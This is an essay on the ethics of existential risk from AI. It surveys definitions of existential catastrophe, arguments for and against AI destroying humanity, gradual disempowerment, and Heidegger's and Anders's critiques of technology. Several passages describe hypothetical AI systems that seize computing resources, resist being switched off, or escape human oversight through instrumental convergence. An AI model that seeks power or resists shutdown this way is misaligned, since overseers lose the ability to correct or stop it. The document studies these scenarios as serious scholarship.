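# Ethics, regulation and existential danger from AI

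## What manufactured risk and existential danger mean

Existential danger is the danger of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Until the middle of the twentieth century, nobody could have caused such an event on purpose or by mistake. Nuclear weapons changed that, and philosophers, sociologists and scientists have argued ever since about which other technologies pose existential danger. Much of that argument is now about artificial intelligence (AI).

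The topic raises two questions. The first is whether a technology can be a source of existential danger. The second is whether existing ethics, which developed around harms that people could survive and learn from, is adequate to a danger of that size. Someone can answer yes to both, believing that AI could kill everyone but that familiar rules about killing and negligence fully cover the case.

A few terms recur in the debate about AI. A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and many people expect AI to be one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Unregulated AI is AI built or used without any binding, enforceable rule aimed at catastrophic harm, though other laws, such as privacy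 and product liability law, may still apply to it.

### Risks without a track record

The phrase "manufactured risk" comes from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. In *Risk and Responsibility*, Giddens (1999) contrasted it with external risk, the risk of events that strike individuals unexpectedly but happen often enough across a whole population to be predictable in aggregate. An insurer with good records can't tell which houses will burn down next year but knows roughly how many will, so it can draw up an actuarial table (a table of how often each kind of loss occurs) and set a premium. Giddens thought the welfare state relied on the same kind of calculation. It treated sickness, disablement and unemployment as accidents of fate and insured everybody against them together.

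Manufactured risk is risk created by human knowledge and technology. There is little past experience to judge it by, and experts may disagree about whether it exists at all. Giddens took his examples from 1990s Britain. One was BSE, a cattle disease that might or might not lead to an outbreak among people who ate beef. Another was Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which suffered severe losses after scientists found that asbestos was toxic and after a series of natural disasters that climate change may have made worse. Although pricing risk was its business, new knowledge could still overturn its commitments years after it had made them.

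Giddens took the broader idea of a risk society from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's book *Risk Society* (1986). Giddens described such a society as living on "a high technological frontier which absolutely no one completely understands". The name is a little misleading, because Giddens did not claim that modern life is more dangerous than medieval life. People in the Middle Ages faced many hazards, but they accepted them as God's will or as the way things were. The idea of risk arose when people set out to control the future, and so made decisions for which somebody might be held responsible.

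People create manufactured risks, but in practice it is often unclear who is responsible, and when the evidence is in dispute it is hard to hold anyone in particular to account. Beck called this "organised irresponsibility". Giddens described a related problem for officials, who cannot know beforehand whether warning the public or reassuring it will prove to be the mistake. If they raise the alarm and little happens, critics accuse them of scaremongering, even when the alarm is the reason little happened. If they reassure the public and turn out to be wrong, critics accuse them of a cover-up.

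Giddens was not writing about extinction. People can survive most manufactured risks, and a natural event such as an asteroid impact could also wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected unprecedented risks to the survival of the species. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) pointed out that societies learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by trial and error, limiting the damage and doing better the next time. This method fails if a catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it, so people would have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before anyone had seen it happen. Bostrom also concluded that we cannot necessarily rely on the moral norms and institutions that grew out of managing survivable risks. He added that markets will tend to supply too little protection against extinction, because it benefits everyone, including those who pay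 nothing towards it.

Insurance does not work for human extinction, because it uses money from the many people who escape a loss to pay the few who suffer it, and nobody would escape extinction. Bostrom noted in a footnote that betting on human extinction makes no sense, because the winner could never collect.

Natural hazards have a long track record, which manufactured risks lack. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argued that this makes them unlikely to end the species in the next hundred. If natural extinction risk were 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. Direct evidence, such as counts of past impacts, also points to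 very low natural risk.

Nobody can do that calculation for a technology that is ten years old. The earliest example is the first atomic bomb test, before which some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding could act only on what they knew, which did not rule it out. Careful calculation helps with new technologies, but less than one might hope. Bostrom pointed out in the 2013 paper that if an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, most of the remaining danger lies in the possible error.

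In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance that various things would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years: about 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, with man-made risk roughly a thousand times as great as natural risk.

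These are one author's judgements as of 2020, and Giddens's point applies to them in full, because there is no table from which anyone could read off 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or as precise, and explains that he meant to show the right order of magnitude. That claim is modest but still informative if one accepts it. Even if Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, the corrected figure would be 1 in 100, which is still far above any of the natural risks. But the list is no use to a reader who thinks nobody can judge even the order of magnitude.

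### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction. This broad definition goes back to Bostrom, who in 2002 sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. A global recession is endurable, while a genocide is terminal for its victims but local. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

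The 2013 version changed "extinction" to "premature extinction" and the other half of the definition to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", a future can be long, populous and technologically brilliant and still count as a catastrophe. Bostrom listed four kinds of catastrophe. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never come close to the most advanced technology possible. It might reach that level in a form so flawed that most of the possible value never appears. Or it might reach that level in a good form but later ruin its prospects. His example of a flawed outcome is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

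Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He deliberately left the threshold vague, but insisted that any existential catastrophe destroys the greater part of our potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* instead specifies "the vast majority" of that potential, so that nobody reads "destruction" as total. It also fairly criticizes the use of "existential risk" to mean the catastrophe itself. Many people also use the term to mean just extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our entire species.

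### Greaves's candidates and their faults

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) went through the possible definitions of the term and looked for cases that each one gets wrong.

The simplest candidate definition is the extinction of the human species. But humanity will certainly go extinct eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Species boundaries also carry no moral weight of their own. Our descendants could evolve into a new species without anything terrible happening. On Greaves's account, humans are special because of their intelligence and their sentience, or capacity to feel. She arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. With "Earth-originating" included, a thriving human settlement on another planet would count as survival, but an unrelated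 alien civilisation would not.

This is a good definition of extinction, but it leaves out outcomes that worry people just as much. After a nuclear war, survivors might live at subsistence level for good. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

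One can define an existential catastrophe by its results, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, nobody could be certain at the time that one had occurred, since a dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse in a decade. The definition also covers some events that seem not to belong. For example, helping a stranger across the road could cause a small delay that changes which children people later conceive, and one of their descendants could found a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not disastrous for the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome or would rationally have spent anything to prevent it.

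The natural repair is to use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A 50% chance of saving ten lives and a 50% chance of saving none has an expected value of five lives saved. In slightly simplified notation, let N be the expected value of the future as things stand, C its expected value if the event in question occurred, and X its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

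N − C > α × (N − X)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. The right-hand side is there because a "large fraction" has to be a fraction of something, and she measures it against what immediate extinction would cost.

Greaves leans towards using evidential probabilities, the ones that the available evidence supports, rather than anyone's actual hunches. She also considers what "if the event occurred" means, using a case in which a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Its grip is permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else goes on hoping until the public finds out. The discovery makes the future look far worse, so if C is what people should expect after the news, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, though, the catastrophe was the takeover. Greaves therefore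 asks what the event would cause, with everything that led up to it held fixed. On this reading, the discovery is evidence of a bad future but does not cause it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but does not cause one.

Bostrom and Ord both chose the word "potential", which could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, and gives the example of a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that extinction is worth 0, that before the takeover humanity could expect a future worth 100, and that the future under the dictatorship is worth 5. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. Humanity has lost about 94% of what it could expect, but the best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading it has lost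 no potential. "Potential" could also mean the value we could expect if humanity followed the best course open to it from now on. This reading fails because lasting tyrannies are catastrophes precisely when people do not follow the best course. Greaves concludes that any workable precise definition of "potential" amounts to expected value.

She also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this condition, a sadist who created a vast number of people in torment for a single century could cause an existential catastrophe even if everything then went back to normal. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently wipes out a large share of humanity's expected value.

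For most arguments about AI, it is enough to define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. An existential risk, or "existential danger" in everyday language, is a risk of such a catastrophe.

### Four cases

The choice of definition matters a great deal for the outcomes people discuss in connection with AI, though little for a plague that kills everyone.

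| Case | Extinction of the human species | Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Permanent loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills every human | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if the future was worth having on balance |
| A permanent AI-backed dictatorship | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe, if it makes nearly all later lives much worse |
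| Sentient successors replace humans | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe, if their lives go about as well as ours would have |
| Humans slowly lose their influence and nobody is killed | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Depends on what becomes of the future once others steer it |

The third case is the most likely to divide readers. Greaves goes further than the table and holds that even machines without feelings could replace us without catastrophe, if they went on to create many other beings whose lives went well. Bostrom suggests that permanently closing off any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people would say that a world without humans is a catastrophe for humans, whatever comes after. The plainer wording above fits their view, since it counts human extinction outright.

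The last case is hard for a different reason, which is that the catastrophe has no clear date. Suppose that companies, armies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better and faster. People stay alive and may be comfortable, but at some point they can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests, which writers on AI call loss of control. Greaves's definition requires an event, and a drift over forty years fits that requirement awkwardly, though one can treat the whole drift as a single event. Ord was willing to count such cases. As Convergence Analysis noted, he dated a slow catastrophe from the point of no return, and he compared a future locked into far less than it could have been to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. The child does not suffer immediately, but the loss may be permanent. The case also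 bears on a distinction in the AI literature between decisive risk, which comes from one sudden and overwhelming event, and accumulative risk, which comes from many smaller harms that add up.

### The moral commitments in a definition

Bostrom wrote that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion", because calling a future flawed requires a view about what a good one would contain. Even though an observer could confirm extinction without any theory of value, explaining why it belongs on the same list as permanent tyranny requires a moral judgment.

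Greaves puts them on one list by counting any event that is nearly as bad as immediate extinction, or worse. This works only if extinction is very bad, which she acknowledges philosophers dispute. Totalists measure how good the world is by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so they consider early extinction an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, an act is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and it is much less clear what such a view implies about people who never come to exist. People who care far more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness may also doubt that extinction would be bad, as may those who think humans harm other animals more than all human happiness can make up for.

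The inequality above doesn't work for anyone who accepts one of these views. If extinction would be no loss, N − X is zero, and even the most trivial setback satisfies the inequality. Greaves expects that such people would still want a term for a locked-in tyranny, but they would need another criterion to define it.

The choice also affects what an estimate means. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI can still give different figures for existential risk if one counts only extinction and the other also counts the dictatorship.

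## The view that AI itself could cause an existential catastrophe

People who hold this view think AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity even if nobody who builds or uses it wants that. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse means someone uses AI to do harm. Misalignment means a system pursues outcomes that conflict with what people wanted from it. Systemic risk arises from the way many AI systems fit into an economy or a political order, even if no single system behaves badly. Only misuse requires a malicious person, so the case for this view rests mainly on misalignment and systemic risk. The most general form of the case, however, is an argument about invention of any kind.

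### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

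His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had no good options. If he kept quiet, other physicists would eventually have found the same thing, and if he explained to them why they should stop publishing, he would have spread the secret himself. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but many cities would probably still have been destroyed.

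The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who break the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all when national security is at stake. People also have very diverse motives, with many acting largely out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

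The nuclear example depends on those few people, but other black balls would not. A new weapon might give such an advantage to whoever strikes first that two frightened governments go to war although neither wanted to. A profitable industrial process might do ruinous damage that falls mostly on outsiders, in which case ordinary firms would cause the devastation by pursuing profit. Better policing of terrorists would not help in either case.

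Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems about right, since the record so far fits both an urn with no black balls and one with a few. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology will ever threaten humanity's survival. The hypothesis also doesn't identify which inventions are black balls, so counting AI among them requires a separate argument about AI.

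### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), analyses a two-premise argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first premise is that AI systems will become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in private. The argument concerns the next few thousand years.

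Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two ways each premise could be false, which they call survival stories.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, point the other way |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every developer gains by continuing while the others stop |
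| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy us | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI create conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety has to be almost perfect for a very long time |

Someone who expects a technical plateau may doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan, or that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that doubts about today's methods matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. They also think disaster may not require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Millions of roughly human-level AI systems might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

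A frightening accident could lead to a ban. On this reasoning, AI safety work has a drawback, because preventing accidents makes a ban less likely. Suppose a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city is unharmed, no ban follows, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. The philosophers don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since stopping an accident also prevents the harm it would do and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They also concede that accidents often change little. For example, no country has banned cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

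Human survival requires only a minimal form of alignment, in which an AI system is indifferent to people and leaves them alone. A system that cared only about abstract mathematics, or that left Earth to explore space, would meet this standard. The problem would remain, however, because a company whose AI left Earth would build another that stayed and worked.

The argument against oversight depends heavily on considering a long period. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity each year. The total risk is about 1% over ten years and about 95% over 3,000 years. Better safety technology could reduce the yearly risk quickly enough to keep the total small. But Cappelen and colleagues expect safety technology to fall behind from time to time, whenever AI gains an ability that existing safeguards don't cover, and they think enough such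 episodes would eventually be fatal. Someone who cares mainly about this century could accept this and still think oversight will probably hold that long.

### Multiplying the chances

If any one of the four stories comes true, humanity survives, so destruction requires all four to fail. Write T, C, A and O for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and read "|" as "given that". Then

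P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

If each of the four stories has a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. If each has a 0.9 chance of failing, the risk is about 0.66, and if each has a 0.1 chance, it is 1 in 10,000. People who differ moderately about each story therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

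The formula is correct whether or not the four stories are independent, because each factor after the first assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. Independence matters when someone estimates the factors. If the stories are independent, the estimate for oversight can be how likely it is to work in general. If they aren't, it has to be how likely oversight is to work in a world where nobody managed to stop the research and the resulting systems have dangerous goals. Safety is harder to achieve in that world, and people easily forget to imagine it. The forum post *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* warns that people can say they are conditioning on the earlier stages without actually doing so.

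Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a reply to the version that appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argued that the stories depend on one another. The best tool for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI, which will work only if it is aligned. Suppose that half of the chance that oversight works comes from aligned AI. If alignment fails, that half is lost, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. If a third of the chance comes from aligned AI and another third from a ban on research, which is a crude form of oversight, the overall risk is about 10.4%.

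Such dependence worsens the outlook, and Grossi adds that one safeguard can also damage another. A ban that eventually collapsed might leave safety researchers with outdated methods just as powerful systems arrived. But the list of survival stories may also be incomplete, which would improve the outlook. Grossi calculates that one more story with a 50% chance of success would halve the risk to 3.125%, and four such stories would cut it to 0.39%.

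All these figures, from 0.39% to 10.4%, come from assuming no knowledge of the chances and splitting them evenly, so they change with the number of possibilities one lists. The calculation is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk, but it is useful for working out what someone must believe to dismiss it. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent catastrophe must be more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed if neither does, in order to put the total risk below 5%.

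Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists have to hold strong opinions. This is fair, but one strong opinion is enough. Somebody who is 99% sure of a technical plateau can be pessimistic about the other three stories and still put the risk below 1%. Svarc, another critic in the same journal, therefore asks whether the difficulties are serious enough to make high confidence in each story unreasonable. It is hard to justify 99% confidence in a technical plateau that lasts thousands of years. The case against confidence in alignment depends on whether powerful systems would come into conflict with people.

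### How harmless goals could lead to a struggle for power

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) sets out the usual argument for such a conflict in numbered premises, slightly shortened below.

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over humans.
2. We may not be able to control such a system.
3. How intelligent a system is and what goals it has are logically independent, so a system we can't control may also have goals that don't match human values.
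4. AI systems are likely to converge on certain subgoals that are harmful to human interests.
5. Therefore it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity.

Bostrom named the ideas behind the third and fourth premises the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The second explains why an AI system would not need malice to cause a catastrophe. An example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky is an advanced AI system whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would improve its chances, and so would staying switched on, but people own the computers and control the switch. If the system is able to take both away from them, it has a reason to do so. The same reasoning applies if the task is to make paperclips, or almost anything else, because resources and survival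 are useful for nearly every purpose.

The argument's conclusion is only that such a system is possible. A forecast would also require evidence that developers are likely to build one. The orthogonality thesis doesn't provide this, since it allows a very intelligent system to have harmless goals just as easily as harmful ones. Vold and Harris deliberately assigned no probabilities, but they thought AI was even less likely to cause extinction directly than through its indirect effects.

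Cappelen and colleagues try to close the gap by noting that goals don't arise at random. Companies want AI workers that reliably promote the company's interests over long periods, often at a rival's expense. This makes conflict more likely, but mostly between companies. Human employees also work for competing firms, and hardly any try to overthrow humanity. The comparison favours the pessimist only if one adds that AI systems might become far more powerful than any employee and might lack the other attachments that restrain employees.

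A second difficulty is that other considerations may outweigh a system's reason to seek power. An attempt to seize computers takes time and could fail, so a system with a small task and a short deadline would usually do better to finish the task. The reasoning is most convincing for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period and has a good chance of succeeding. Defenders can reply that companies are trying to build systems that work for longer with less supervision, and that the chance of success rises with capability. The two theses can't settle whether training produces systems with such goals, because that is a factual question.

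Critics have also doubted that an AI system would get so far ahead by improving itself. In the traditional story, a system designs a better version of itself, which does the same, and so on until the result is beyond human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once speculated that every form of intelligence might run into a "wall of complexity". The philosopher David Chalmers listed other obstacles, such as shortages of resources, or diminishing returns that make further improvement not worthwhile. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems would not want to improve themselves. Instrumental convergence seems to support this objection, because a more capable successor whose goals might differ is a threat to a system that aims to survive and keep its goals. One possible reply is that a system might find a way to pass its goals on, or that human engineers will make the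 improvements whatever the system prefers.

The AI company Mechanize raised a more general objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Mechanize argued that the two offer parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. The objection also has force against the numbered argument, because a claim that something is possible is hard to refute by observation. But researchers can test parts of the argument. If instrumental convergence is a good guide to real systems, AI agents with difficult tasks should sometimes try to get resources or access that nobody gave them.

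### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasted two hypotheses about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Under the decisive hypothesis, it would happen through an event such as a system outwitting everyone and seizing control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions would gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a triggering event caused a collapse from which society couldn't recover.

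She has in mind familiar disruptions, including mass-produced false information, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Only some of these need malicious users. A healthy society could survive any one of them. The danger comes from their interaction, for instance if people who no longer trust the news or the government can't agree on how to respond to a financial crash. The trigger could then be an event that the same society would have easily withstood twenty years earlier.

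This argument is attractive because it starts from harms that already exist and does not require superintelligence. But it does not fully explain how many harms would add up to an existential catastrophe. The damage would have to accumulate faster than people repair it and pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Kasirzadeh discusses what to consider in setting such a threshold but leaves evaluating it to others. Societies have survived wars, plagues and depressions, often ones that struck several countries at once, so the claim that a collapse would be permanent needs more support than the claim that things could get much worse.

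Slow harms are difficult to study even on a small scale. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses a person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. The replies might make the person more suspicious over time, even if someone checking them one at a time would find each sympathetic and unobjectionable. If the person became isolated, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had caused the isolation or whether the person had turned to the assistant because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues say they don't assume such harms are as severe as existential ones. Their paper supports the claim that accumulating harms are easy to miss, but it doesn't show that they end in collapse.

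### An economy that stops needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe that might involve no collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people will be less able to steer them.

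They illustrate how things work now with a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money to spend. Customers have money mainly because they too can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has paid for labour.

A coffee importer, for example, might start letting an AI system choose suppliers and negotiate prices because it does this faster and better than the staff. Rivals that insist on human approval for each decision then lose business, so they copy the first importer or close. An employer has to train each new buyer for years and pay at least the minimum wage and social security contributions, but it can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Seeing this, fewer young people learn the trade, and firms stop paying to train them. Human buyers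 become scarcer and less skilled even before AI can do the whole job, which gives importers another reason to switch.

When the same thing happens in most industries, wages shrink as a share of the economy. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, household spending shrinks as well, and businesses turn to the customers who have money. Increasingly, these are other businesses run by AI, which need electricity, land and computer chips. People may not mind for a while, since they might live comfortably on shares, benefits or a universal basic income while the economy grows quickly. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are no poorer than before but have less and less say over what the economy produces.

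The next stage is absolute disempowerment. AI-run businesses can use land and energy more profitably than people can, so they outbid people for both, and a data centre replaces the coffee farm. Food and housing become too expensive for many people, even though the economy is richer than ever by the usual measures.

Voters may struggle to make the government step in, because a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, and no longer on its citizens' labour, has less reason to listen to them. Companies that have grown rich through AI can spend some of that money influencing policy and public opinion. AI may also produce much of the news and entertainment and provide companionship, which would affect what people want and whether they can organise to get it. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. On this account, people eventually can't obtain the resources they need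 to live.

Every AI system in this story could do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough. The story raises some doubt about the list of four ways to survive, where alignment means only that an AI system's own goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. Each system might meet that definition while their combined effect left people without any meaningful choice, which Cappelen and colleagues count as destruction.

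The economic part of the path is plausible up to a point. Competitive pressure to automate is real, and the path requires no conspiracy or sudden leap in capability. But it does require AI to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, and past technologies replaced them only in some. It is also less clear that humanity as a whole would lose power. If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, and wealth might become extremely concentrated among the owners. That could be terrible, and if it became permanent it might well be an existential catastrophe, but the owners would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners might be in charge only in name, since AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to supervise.

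How far this would go depends on how much of our present influence comes from being needed and how much comes from laws, votes and property rights that could last after we are no longer needed. We can learn little about this from history, because every state and economy so far has depended on human labour.

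## The view that modern technology as a whole needs a new ethics

The arguments so far locate the danger in AI or in particular inventions. Some German philosophers writing after the Second World War located it in modern technology as a whole, including the parts that work as people want. Among them were Martin Heidegger and two of his students from the 1920s, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas. Anders and Jonas were Jewish and left Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi party. Heidegger wanted a new way of thinking and had little interest in moral rules. Anders believed that human feeling had fallen behind human power. Only Jonas tried to work out the ethics that he thought the new powers required.

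### Heidegger on treating everything as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, Heidegger accepted the ordinary view that technology, whether a sawmill or a jet aircraft, is a means to human ends. But he thought this view overlooked that technology changes how things look to the people who live with it, even before anyone chooses an end.

Heidegger's examples mostly come from the countryside. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A mining company treats a valley as a deposit of coal to dig out, stockpile and burn when a factory needs steam. An old wooden bridge leaves the Rhine as it was, but to the operators of a hydroelectric plant the river is a supply of water pressure. Heidegger imagined someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replied that it is one only in the sense that the holiday industry can send tour groups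 to look at it.

Heidegger used the word "enframing" (*Gestell* in German) for the outlook in which everything appears as "standing-reserve", meaning roughly stock ready for use. This outlook extends to people, as he noticed in talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He described a forester who walks the same woodland path as his grandfather did but works for the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. The wood he measures becomes paper for magazines that shape what readers think.

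Heidegger thought enframing was dangerous for two reasons. First, people who treat everything as stock come close to treating themselves as stock, even while they pose as masters of the earth. Second, enframing crowds out other ways of seeing, until people no longer notice that it is one way among several. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that Heidegger defined humanity by our ability to see the world in different ways. If we lost that ability, we would lose our humanity, although everyone might still be alive and well fed.

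Heidegger feared that people would lose the ability to see the world in other ways, which is a different danger from extinction. He wrote that the threat "does not come in the first instance from the potentially lethal machines". Seeburger quotes another passage, in which Heidegger expected an uncanny change in the world precisely if the hydrogen bombs did not explode and human life went on. Such a loss could still be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, but someone would have to show that it was permanent, and Heidegger gave no way to tell. He did not think the loss was inevitable, and he quoted the poet Hölderlin, who wrote that a saving power grows where the danger is.

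Heidegger also observed that people become more eager to master technology the more it threatens to slip from their control. He thought this eagerness rested on the same view of technology as a mere means. In his view, research on keeping AI systems under human control would be one more effort to manage useful stock, and the danger he described would remain even if that research succeeded completely. In *Heidegger on Technology’s Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, a sympathetic study from 2025, Thomson recommends stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once. He also notes that the world found a fairly simple answer to nuclear weapons, never to use them again, but has no such agreement about newer technologies such as gene editing. Stepping back is reasonable advice for a philosopher, but it doesn't help an official who has to approve or refuse something within days.

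A larger weakness is that the theory barely distinguishes between dangers. In a 1949 lecture that he later reworked into the essay on technology, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that treats the two as essentially the same can't help people decide which dangers are worse, as an ethics must.

### Anders on the limits of imagination

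Anders worried more than Heidegger about the bomb itself. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly "the obsolescence of human beings", 1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but nobody can picture, mourn or repent of that many deaths.

Anders thought that above a certain size, the larger a crime is, the less horror people feel before committing it. Someone who could never stab a neighbour may feel very little when he presses a button that destroys a city, because the deed is too big for him to take in emotionally. Division of labour makes this worse. Each worker in a weapons factory sees only one component, makes it carefully and goes home with a clear conscience.

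From 1959, Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber and later spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Anders thought Eatherly's guilt was the healthy response and that everyone else's calm needed explaining. Later writers disputed how far guilt explained Eatherly's troubles, so his case is weak evidence for the theory.

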